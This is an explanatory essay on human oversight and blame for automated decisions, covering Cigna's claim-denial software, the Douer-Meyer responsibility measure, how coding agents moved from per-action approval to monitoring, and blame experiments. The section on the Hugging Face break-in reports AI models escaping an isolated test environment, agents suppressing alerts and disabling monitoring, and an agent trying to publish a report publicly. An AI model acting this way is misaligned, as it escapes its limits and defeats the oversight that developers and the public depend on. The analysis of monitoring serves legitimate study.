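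The system saved money partly by making claims cheaper to deny. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed it, said Cigna used to pay many small claims because reviewing them cost more than paying them. In 2014, for example, it was paying every claim for one test for nerve damage. Officials added the test to the PxDx list after estimating that this would let Cigna turn down more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million.

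By Baum and Laux's test, the doctors were in the loop for denials, because a denial needed their signature. They had no part in the automatic approvals. Muney said that PxDx claims were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that". The alleged 20-second checks of Lavender's targets lasted more than 16 times as long as the doctors' reviews.

One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, whose $350 blood test confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which is hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer sided with him seven months after the test. The second doctor had looked at his records and still decided badly, so more time with the file would not have been enough in his case. Van Terheyden was also unusual in appealing, since Cigna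 estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

### What Cigna disputes

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and that nobody loses care, since the review happens after treatment. It later added that the process is "not powered by AI or an algorithm" (quoted in Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). PxDx may well not be AI in the current sense, but it checks two codes against a list, which is an algorithm by any ordinary definition.

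In court, Cigna says the figure of 1.2 seconds is inaccurate. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), it says doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information" submitted with the claim, and could then approve the denial. Cigna's account does not mention the patient's medical records. The two sides therefore disagree about how long the reviews took, but perhaps less about which information the doctors used.

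### "Pushes the button"

The main lawsuit, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, began in a California federal court in July 2023. Under the terms of Cigna's health plans, a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. The company argued that it had kept this promise because its doctors were the ones using the software.

Judge Dale Drozd disagreed in March 2025. He held that the plan's plain language did not let an algorithm decide even if "a medical director pushes the button", according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He let some of the plaintiffs go ahead with a claim that Cigna breached its duty under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, to run the plans in their members' interests, and with a claim of unfair competition under California law.

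Drozd dismissed a third claim, for the unpaid benefits, because the plaintiffs had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the money. Cigna may therefore have been entitled to refuse a payment and still have breached its duty by the way it decided. The plaintiffs' argument for such a breach depends on the wording of Cigna's own documents, and it would have been much weaker if the plans had promised only that "Cigna" would decide.

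A similar promise matters in the lawsuit over nH Predict, an algorithm that UnitedHealth allegedly used to cut off care for elderly patients. In 2025 a Minnesota judge let the contract claims proceed because the insurer had stated in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. UnitedHealth has since had to hand over internal information, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026).

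Plaintiffs first have to show that the software handled their claims. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* describes this as a common difficulty. Three of the six people who sued Cigna in California dropped out at this point. A Cigna medical officer swore that PxDx had not processed their claims, and they had no evidence to the contrary.

Neither side has won yet. Cigna (2025) formally denied that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims violated ERISA. It has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Its witnesses are giving evidence jointly for this case and a second class action, which Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023) lists in Connecticut. In August 2026 the parties proposed a 29 October deadline for the California plaintiffs to ask the court to let them represent a wider class of patients. The trial date was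 then 30 November 2027, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The defendants in both cases are Cigna companies, not the doctors who signed the denials and whose names were on the letters.

### Laws that require a clinician to decide

California passed SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, in 2024, effective January 2025. It bars "an artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may make that decision. Because the law covers any software tool, an insurer would gain little by arguing that its system is not AI.

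California already required a clinician to make these decisions, and the plaintiffs in the Cigna case rely on that older rule. SB 1120 is more specific, requiring the clinician to consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history as applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances. A doctor who saw only two codes and a coverage policy would struggle to show they had done so.

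Other states word their laws differently. Texas has barred automated systems from making adverse decisions, wholly or partly, since September 2025. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent medical judgment, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. "Individually" seems to rule out signing in batches, but "solely" leaves room for token review, much as it does in the GDPR.

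None of these laws sets a minimum time for each case or requires insurers to publish how often their doctors disagree with the software. They also generally don't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most American workers who get insurance through their job. Federal law governs those plans, which makes the ERISA claim against Cigna more important.

### Putting a number on the reviewer

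*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a measure that a regulator could use to tell whether a clinician "decides". It measures how much uncertainty about the final action remains once the machine's output is known. If none remains, the person added nothing of their own.

They measure uncertainty as entropy, a quantity from information theory. Entropy is low when you can usually guess what will happen and high when you can't. The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and the toss of a coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. In general, if an action Z has several possible outcomes, each with probability p, its entropy is

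$$H(Z) = -\sum p \log_2 p$$

For a machine that gives a recommendation Y to a person who then acts, the measure is

$$\text{Responsibility} = \frac{H(Z \mid Y)}{H(Z)}$$

The numerator is the average uncertainty about the person's action when you know the recommendation, and the denominator is the uncertainty when you don't. The ratio ranges from 0, when the recommendation fully determines the action, to 1, when knowing the recommendation doesn't help you predict the action.

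Suppose an insurer's software recommends paying half of all claims and denying the other half. A doctor reviews each recommendation and reverses 2% of each kind. The reversals cancel out, so the doctor still pays half the claims and denies half, and the bottom line is one bit. Once you know the recommendation, there is a 98% chance that the doctor followed it and a 2% chance that she didn't:

$$-(0.98 \log_2 0.98 + 0.02 \log_2 0.02) \approx 0.14$$

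The doctor scores 0.14. If she reversed 20% of each kind, the same sum with 0.8 and 0.2 would give 0.72.

| Recommendations reversed | Reversals in 1,000 claims | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 20 | 0.14 |
| 5% | 50 | 0.29 |
| 20% | 200 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 500 | 1 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 0 |

When reversals are rare, the score rises faster than the reversal rate because entropy gives extra weight to rare outcomes. A score of 0.14 therefore does not mean that the doctor decided 14% of the claims.

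### The same score for a monitor

If the software pays and denies claims by itself while the doctor watches and can reverse any result, she is on the loop instead of in it. If she reverses 2% of its denials and 2% of its payments, then out of 1,000 claims she changes 10 of the software's 500 denials to payments and 10 of its 500 payments to denials. The approver produced the same numbers, and the formula uses nothing else, so as a monitor she also scores 0.14, or 0.72 if she reverses 20%.

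Douer and Meyer make the same point with an autonomous weapon. In their model, the operator has to choose between engaging and aborting under either arrangement, and the arrangements differ only in which choice requires action. They conclude that the difference "is not always as substantial as commonly perceived".

This holds only if time doesn't matter, as they acknowledge. A monitor who releases a payment after a month scores the same as one who releases it within the hour, though the patient may have borrowed money while waiting for it. The arrangement can also affect the reversal rate, because claims go through unreviewed while a monitor is on holiday.

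Cigna's arrangement differs from both examples because its doctors saw only the proposed denials. Suppose the software pays 500 claims automatically and proposes to deny the other 500, and the doctor refuses to sign 2% of the denials. Over all 1,000 claims, her score is about 0.07, half the earlier figure, because she can influence only half the results.

Calculating the score from the proposed denials alone would be a mistake. Every recommendation in that group is the same, so knowing it adds no information, and the formula gives the doctor a score of 1 even if she refuses to sign only one denial in 500. An insurer could therefore make its reviewers look fully responsible by choosing which claims to count, much as a bank can move its analyst in or out of the loop by redefining the process.

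### What the score leaves out

The measure captures a kind of influence but doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. A doctor who ignores the software and tosses a coin gets the maximum score of 1. A doctor who always does the opposite of what the software recommends scores 0 because her decisions are completely predictable, even though she changes every result.

A careful doctor can also score close to zero. If the software is nearly always right, a doctor who studies each file for ten minutes will nearly always agree with it and score about the same as a colleague who signs without looking. In Douer and Meyer's numerical example, the score drops below 20% once the machine is more than twice as good as the person at telling the two kinds of case apart, and approaches zero when the machine is three times as good.

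But when the person and the machine's designers weigh the two kinds of mistake very differently, the score rises to between 40% and 50%, even if the machine is three times as good as the person. An insurer may tune its software to avoid paying for unnecessary tests, while a doctor may worry more about leaving a patient with the bill. The doctor then has good reason to overrule accurate software, provided she has the time and information to do it.

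The score is also an average over many cases, so it is a poor guide to any single one. Douer and Meyer contrast it with an older measure by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, which applies to a single past outcome. In that measure, an agent's responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the agent's choice made the difference. Van Terheyden's denial needed a doctor's signature, so if withholding it would have stopped the denial, N is zero and the doctor's responsibility is 1. The same doctor's average score would be close to 0 if she signed nearly everything, because it reflects how she generally used her power over claims rather than whether she had power over this one.

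Neither figure establishes fault. Douer and Meyer worry that calling people responsible for results they barely influenced exposes them to unjust liability, and they hope the score could change how the law treats them. Their concern seems right for a doctor whose employer allows her one second per claim. A low score would be a poor defence for a doctor who had an hour and spent it on something else, but the formula does not account for that difference.

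### What people contribute and what they feel

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the measure on 60 students in Tel Aviv. The students played quality inspectors in a factory. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and defective items tended to be longer than intact ones, but their lengths overlapped. A light showed the machine's classification, red for defective and green for intact. The students then accepted or rejected the item and found out at once whether they were right.

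For half the students, the rectangles were hard to tell apart. Everyone worked with two machines, a weak one that caught 69% of the defects and a strong one that caught 87%. Douer and Meyer compared each group's measured responsibility with the best level, meaning the score of someone who made ideal use of both the rectangle and the light:

| Student's task | Machine | Best level | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
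| Hard | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Easy | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Easy | Strong | 47% | 60% |

The large gap is in the second row. Students who could barely tell the rectangles apart kept overruling a machine that was much better at it. They contributed nearly four times as much as they should have, and did worse than if they had followed the light.

The students also rated how much they had relied on themselves instead of the machine, and their ratings closely followed the pattern of their measured responsibility. Students with the hard task gave themselves 2.5 out of 7 with the strong machine and 4.3 with the weak one. Douer and Meyer put the ratings and the measured responsibility on a common scale before comparing them, so the match is in the pattern, not the exact amounts. The ratings also depended more on how good the machine seemed than on what the student had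 contributed.

In a second experiment, 30 students did the hard task with two strong machines. One machine shared their priorities, while the other caught almost every defect but also flagged 65% of the intact items. The model predicts that a sensible person's share would rise from 12% with the first machine to 73% with the second. Across the two experiments, the model's predictions correlated strongly with both what people did and what they felt.

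Insurance doctors might judge their own contribution less accurately than the students did. The students had up to 30 seconds to look at each item and saw afterward whether they had been right. A doctor who signs a wrong denial may hear about it only if the patient appeals, and Cigna expected 95% of patients not to appeal. The experiment also covers only how the students judged themselves and another person in the same position, not how outsiders would assign blame.

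### How often officials overrule

The published figures on Cigna cover the number of denials and the time doctors spent on them, but not how often a doctor refused to sign, which the formula requires.

Reversal rates are available for some public officials. In Catalonia, prison staff use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. They disagreed with its result in 3.2% of cases, according to a 2021 investigation by the newspaper *La Vanguardia*. In the simple example with two equally common recommendations, that rate would score about 0.20. But the staff can also influence the result beforehand, because they answer many of the questions RisCanvi uses to calculate the risk, and the disagreement rate doesn't measure that influence.

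Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova published a more revealing study in 2020. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-protection hotline decide which reports to investigate, with the help of software that scores the risk to the child. A technical fault made the software display some wrong scores. The staff did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the software when its score was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

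The hotline staff could do this because they had other information, including what the caller had just told them. A reversal rate alone would not have shown it, since staff who overruled the software at random could have had the same rate. The fault let the researchers compare the scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen. A regulator could run a similar test on an insurer by slipping claims with known errors into the doctors' queue and counting how many they refuse to sign.

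## Coding agents: from approving each action to monitoring

Cigna decided how its doctors would review claims, but programmers who use coding agents can largely choose how closely to supervise them. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and uses the results to decide what to do next. Many users have moved from approving each step to letting the agent run, and in August 2026 Anthropic made that the default for most of its subscribers.

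### The permission prompt

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug that charges some of an online shop's customers twice for delivery. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code's original default required her approval before the agent ran a command or changed a file, which made her a gate in Baum and Laux's terms.

A programmer who approves each of an agent's actions can give up that role gradually. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that Codex users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. Claude Code users can write rules that let certain commands through without a prompt, or switch off every prompt with an option that Anthropic named "dangerously-skip-permissions". A programmer who switches off every prompt is on the loop while she keeps watching and out of the loop if she stops.

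By June 2026, about half of the people using Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one such rule, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic says 43% had rules covering a whole programming language, such as Python, and considers these rules almost as permissive as allowing every command. With such a rule, the agent might delete files through a Python script without a prompt but still prompt the programmer for a harmless command. A quarter of sessions started with all the prompts off.

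### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that lasts until the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

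Anthropic concludes that experienced users still exercise oversight but have switched from approving actions to monitoring them. The switch is more certain than the claim that oversight has continued. Someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one before it runs and rarely needs to interrupt, so interruptions should rise when users stop approving each step, even if they aren't watching more carefully. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks.

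Users interrupt mostly for mundane reasons. In 32% of cases they were supplying missing technical information or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of the common reasons Anthropic lists is specifically about stopping a dangerous action. Monitoring also gets harder as turns get longer. Half of all turns last about 45 seconds or less, but the longest 0.1% nearly doubled in length in three months, to over 45 minutes.

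Anthropic used the loop terms more loosely for other companies' agents that run on its models. It estimated that 73% of these agents' actions had a human in the loop "in some way". Claude classified the actions and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true figure is probably lower. The estimate also does not measure how many actions a person approved, because "in some way" covers much more than approval.

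The study advised governments against requiring people to approve every action, on the grounds that this would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic benefits commercially when its agents run longer, so the advice needs better support than a rise in interruptions. An experiment Anthropic published six months later provides some of that support.

### Software takes over the gate

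Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Nearly all the proposed actions may be fine, or people may be clicking without reading. Douer and Meyer's responsibility measure cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the proposal is always to go ahead. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they are willing to refuse when a decision seems to deserve thought.

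Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study to measure how often people refuse dangerous commands at approval prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

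The testers caught just six commands that the software missed. Using both together would therefore have raised the total from 937 to 943.

The testers were working in a test environment, where they had no code of their own to lose, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Programmers protecting a live system might well do better than 13.6%, but they would have to do far better to match the software. Research on automation bias would also predict the drop over a long session.

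On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check, called "auto mode", the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The software examines each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public website instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

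OpenAI had released something similar in April. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a separate agent, instead of the user, decides whether Codex may act outside its sandbox, the restricted area in which it normally works.

Both systems still have an approval gate, but software operates it. The programmer is now on the loop if she is there to monitor the agent. Nuro, a self-driving technology company, runs research agents in auto mode overnight, and its engineers review the finished work in the morning. The engineers are out of the loop while they sleep, even though auto mode is the same setting they would use while monitoring the agents.

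Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

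### Reviewing the finished code

Even if nobody approves each step the agent takes, someone may have to approve the result. Programmers usually submit their work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a colleague can check before it joins the main code. The agent can rewrite the shop's delivery charges overnight, but if the shop requires approval, customers won't see the new version until a colleague approves it.

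*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this check at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer with AI. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company attributed about 90% of them to AI. The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise.

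Human review shrank over the same period:

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests had tripled, while the number of reviewers had grown by only half. Nearly a third of pull requests now had no human review, and about half had only an approval without comment.

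Developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem, so undiscovered security holes don't affect the revert rate, and a flat rate doesn't show that the missing reviews were harmless. He and colleagues treat the flat rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality and accept that it misses defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. The rate also doesn't show whether automated reviewers caught what people used to catch or people had never caught much.

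The company's reviewers do not seem to have given AI-written code less scrutiny than other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, they found that those marked as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review. Overload is a better explanation. The person who set the target without finding enough reviewers therefore had more influence over the quality of review than a colleague who clicked "approve", but only the colleague's name is attached to the change.

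Elsewhere, AI-written code does get less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organizations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Pull requests that used AI were less likely to get human review, typically by about eight percentage points. By June 2026, reviewers were writing far fewer comments per line than in early 2024, whether or not the pull request used AI. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by a human working with AI closed without any explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code they were changing got approval faster than core members.

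### Who answers for a bad action

Now suppose that the agent, while fixing the delivery charges, deletes the shop's order records.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which apply to individual subscribers, make the user "responsible for all Inputs you submit to our Services and all Actions". Actions are things the service does on the user's behalf, such as manipulating software. As far as the law allows, the terms also cap Anthropic's liability to a user at $100 or six months' payments, whichever is greater, and require the user to cover Anthropic's losses from claims over their use of the service. OpenAI's *Business terms* make a business customer "responsible for all activities that occur under your account".

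These clauses do not distinguish approving from monitoring. A programmer who approved the deletion, one who was watching and failed to stop it, and one who was asleep would all be responsible. In its terms, Anthropic also tells users not to rely on an action without independently confirming its accuracy, but in auto mode they often can't do that until the agent has acted. The clause on responsibility makes no exception for dangerous commands that Anthropic's check lets through. In Britain, by contrast, a company whose software takes over the driving from a person will also become responsible for the driving.

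OpenAI may have gone further and made monitoring a duty. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Service Terms*, a page that tracks changes to the company's terms, summarises a 2026 update as requiring users of autonomous agents to set limits and monitor them, and as making users liable for the agents' transactions. If that summary is right, someone who leaves an agent running overnight without monitoring it could be breaking the contract.

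A contract of this kind binds only the provider and its customer. Shoppers whose orders disappeared would most likely complain to the shop, which might then discipline the programmer, depending on its own rules, if it has any. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners, including one at a government ministry where 94% of staff used generative AI daily while the policies on it were still being written.

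Some open-source projects have clearer rules. The Linux kernel's guidance makes the human who submits AI-generated code responsible for reviewing it and for the contribution as a whole. The LLVM compiler project's policy, adopted in early 2026, requires "a human in the loop". Contributors must read and review what the AI wrote before asking anyone else to, and they remain accountable for it. LLVM also bars agents from acting in the project's online spaces without human approval. Unlike the providers' terms, LLVM's policy specifies what the accountable person must do, and monitoring alone is not enough.

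Employers could make similar distinctions for each action. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) proposes a shared system in which an organization specifies who must be involved in an agent's decision and whether that person approves, corrects or only monitors it. With such a record, the shop could at least tell whether the programmer had a duty to stop the deletion or only an opportunity to do so.

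### A break-in that nobody approved

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable unreleased one in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The models found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to City & State PA (2026). They did this without a user's request or an employee's approval.

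Fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI in August. California opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company, in his words "to hold it accountable" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

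Bonta argues that OpenAI broke California's law on unfair business practices and that its conduct is a public nuisance, meaning it puts the public at risk. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a court to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices. Bonta is also asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation.

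The case rests on OpenAI's decision to run the tests. Bonta calls the attack foreseeable because the company chose to test models it knew to be dangerous "without proper oversight" (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). This argument resembles Horowitz's view that a commander who authorizes a mission is accountable for what follows.

The suit also reverses Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap by treating unpredictability as a reason to hold the maker responsible. California alleges that OpenAI knew its models "do not behave predictably" and should therefore have contained them better. If Bonta can prove that OpenAI knew this, he has the stronger position, because an escape was foreseeable even if this break-in was not.

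OpenAI responds that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It says it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. The comparison with other labs could help OpenAI if the court asks what a reasonable developer would have done, but the court could also find that the other labs were careless.

More human monitors might not have been enough. According to Boone, Bonta pointed to OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. An employee who relies on those alerts is much like a German technical supervisor whose car fails to report a danger, and it would be unfair to blame the employee for missing what the agents had hidden.

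California's case targets the company, not the staff who ran the tests. The Hugging Face break-in had no equivalent of Rafaela Vasquez, who was alone in the driver's seat with a phone. Officials do sometimes pursue individuals at AI companies. In June, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over alleged harm to consumers.

The dispute is partly about whether OpenAI has explained itself. Smalley reports that the state alleges the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. No court has yet ruled on the explanation or the break-in.

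## Experiments on who gets blamed

In most real cases, new wording came with new machinery, training or law, so it is hard to isolate the wording's effect on blame. Psychologists can change one detail of a story and keep the rest the same. In most of the experiments below, online participants read about an accident and rated how much each party was to blame. The experimenters varied what they called the machine, what job the human had, or how much the human could have done.

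### Changing only the name

Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, came closest to testing a label by itself. They wrote 24 short accident reports, each in two versions that were identical except that one was about an "autonomous robot" and the other about a "machine". In one report, a metal rod that the robot (or machine) is moving pierces the shoulder of a worker who is repairing a conveyor belt in a car factory. Each of 145 participants read eight reports, four about a robot and four about a machine. They rated the robot or machine and a human manager who was directly responsible for health and safety.

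On a seven-point scale, people blamed the robot 0.29 points more than the machine. A second study with 143 people found a difference of 0.35 points. Participants also thought the robot had more agency, meaning abilities such as planning and self-control, which seems to be why they blamed it more. Their blame for the manager differed by only 0.03 points, which could easily be chance.

The label therefore slightly increased the robot's blame without reducing the manager's. This was possible because participants rated the two separately instead of dividing a fixed amount of blame between them. But the manager was not operating or watching the robot, so the result may not apply to someone in Rafaela Vasquez's position.

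Dawtry and Callan's third study included an operator. They told 282 people about an armed robot that fired during a raid on a terrorist's compound and fatally wounded a girl. Half the participants read about a more sophisticated robot, with better sensors and target tracking. They blamed the robot more, giving it 3.53 points compared with 2.95 for the simpler one. But the officer who ordered its use scored about 5 in both cases, and the technical operator scored 4.73 with the sophisticated robot and 4.90 with the simpler one, a difference that could be due to chance. The study changed what the robot could do as well as how it was described, and people still blamed the humans more than the robot.

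### In, on and out of the loop

Reimann and Kneer (2026) compared the three loop arrangements in *In the loop, out of sync*. They told 260 people about a hospital's AI system that put a patient in the wrong priority group, after which the patient died. In one version, a human had to authorize the system's decisions. In another, a human intervened only when necessary. In the third, people had in effect given up control once the system was running. Participants rated the responsibility of the AI, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

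Ratings of the nurse, the IT staff and the board were very similar whether the human was in or on the loop, but differed when the human was out of the loop. The difference was largest for the nurse, at more than 1.39 standard deviations, as one would expect if people seldom blame someone who had no part in a decision. Ratings of the AI hardly changed.

Reimann and Kneer point out that scholars and regulators attach great importance to whether a human is in or on the loop, while the public seems largely insensitive to it. They could have missed a small difference, since fewer than 100 people read each version. The work is also at an early stage. The conference programme of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology lists it as a poster (ESPP, 2026).

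Even this experiment does not isolate the effect of the wording, because its stories described three different jobs. No published study appears to vary only the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop". To do that, an experimenter would have to give every reader the same story, about a nurse with a screen and 20 seconds to object, and change only what the hospital's manual called her. People barely distinguished between the two arrangements when the jobs differed, so the words alone would probably have little effect on blame. The effect might be larger if "in the loop" led readers to imagine that the nurse had more control than she did in the story.

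### Swapping the driver and the monitor

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, varied whether a human or a machine did each of two jobs in a car. One driver drove, and the other monitored and was supposed to step in if the first made a mistake. In the first study, 786 people read about crashes that killed a pedestrian and rated each driver from 0 to 100.

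In some crashes, the first driver was on a safe course until the monitor wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. People mainly blamed the monitor, the only one to make a mistake, and whether the monitor was a human or a machine made no reliable difference.

In other crashes, the first driver headed for the pedestrian and the monitor failed to intervene, so both were at fault. The machine side's blame score was 68 when machines did both jobs, 57 when a machine drove and a human monitored, and 53 when a human drove and a machine monitored. The machine's mistake was the same in each comparison, so sharing the car with a human reduced its blame by 11 to 15 points.

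Awad and colleagues ran five studies of crashes in which both drivers failed. The table shows the estimated number of extra points that people gave a driver for being human, and for being the monitor:

| Study | People | Extra for being human | Extra for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Four combinations of drivers | 786 | 16.9 | −1.8 |
| 2. Human and machine share the car | 382 | 17.5 | −6.8 |
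| 3. The car must hit one person or five | 389 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 4. The crash appears as a news story | 375 | 10.7 | −0.1 |
| 5. The same, with a national sample | 2,000 | 2.6 | 1.4 |

The human got more blame every time, but the gap was under three points in the largest and most representative sample. The 17-point gap is best cited alongside this smaller one. Being a monitor rather than the person at the wheel had a small effect on blame in most of the studies, and the effect went in both directions. People might blame a monitor more for being the last driver who could have prevented the crash, or less for not being at the wheel.

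An experiment with robots seems to contradict this. *Darn You, R2! When Do We Blame Robots?*, an NC State press release, describes how Caleb Furlough, Thomas Stokes and Douglas Gillan showed 164 people several workplace accidents. People usually blamed the human if the human was operating the robot, but usually blamed the robot if it was autonomous and the human was monitoring it. A worker who moved from operating a robot to monitoring one would therefore escape much of the blame.

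The conflict is smaller than it looks. According to the researchers' abstract, which the university printed below its announcement, people blamed autonomous robots almost as much as humans, so the monitors still received much of the blame. Furlough and colleagues also changed two things at once, turning the human from an operator into a monitor and the robot from a tool into something that acted by itself. Awad and colleagues' machine could act by itself in both roles, so swapping the roles did not change its autonomy.

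The way people gave their answers may also have affected the results. Furlough's participants divided the blame among the human, the robot and the surroundings, so giving more to the robot left less for the others, whereas Awad's participants could give both drivers a high score.

### One culprit, two culprits or nobody knows

People sometimes blame machines more than humans. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) reports two studies, with 198 and 317 participants, that described crashes in which either a human or a machine was driving alone. Participants blamed the machine more overall for the same mistakes, even though they expected machines to make more mistakes in those situations. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard, but could not confirm this.

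This is compatible with the earlier findings, which Edmond Awad also worked on. When a machine drives alone, there is nobody else in the car to blame. If a human in the car also fails, people can blame the human instead, and they have much more practice at judging humans.

*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies with 628 people, using stories about driving, medicine and military decisions. In each story, a human and a machine both acted autonomously, so neither was supervising the other. People blamed whichever had broken a norm, and it made no difference whether that was the human or the machine. This agrees with the crashes in which only the monitor made a mistake.

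When nobody can tell who made a mistake, people hold a human more responsible if their teammate is an AI than if it is another human. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) asked about 1,800 people in four studies to consider a two-member team that handled bank loans. The team had done something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants, but the story gave no reason to suspect one member more than the other. The difference in the human's responsibility rating was 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale.

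They did this even when they imagined being that employee themselves. In the fourth study, people gave themselves 55.6 points if they had worked with an AI and 45.3 if they had worked with a person, even though blaming the AI might have protected them. Nyilasy and colleagues did not register their plans in advance, which leaves more room for chance findings, but the effect appeared in all four studies.

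They explain this by autonomy: participants saw the AI as less free to choose than a person, so they put more of the responsibility on the human. The same idea fits the robot experiments, in which people blamed a machine more if it seemed autonomous. A company might therefore benefit from calling its product "autonomous" in advertisements and "an assistant" after an accident, although Dawtry and Callan's results suggest that a label alone has a small effect.

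### Blame without control

Experiments can test two predictions that follow from Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone: that people will blame an operator who had little control, and that the operator's presence will protect the technology or its maker from blame.

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022), 250 people each read one of five stories about a partly automated car. The car drives well for a long time, then reaches a situation it cannot handle and tells the driver to take over immediately. The driver fails to do so, and the car crashes. In one story, the driver had been watching the road throughout. In the other four, the driver had been looking for a podcast, reading the news, thinking about dinner or daydreaming about a holiday.

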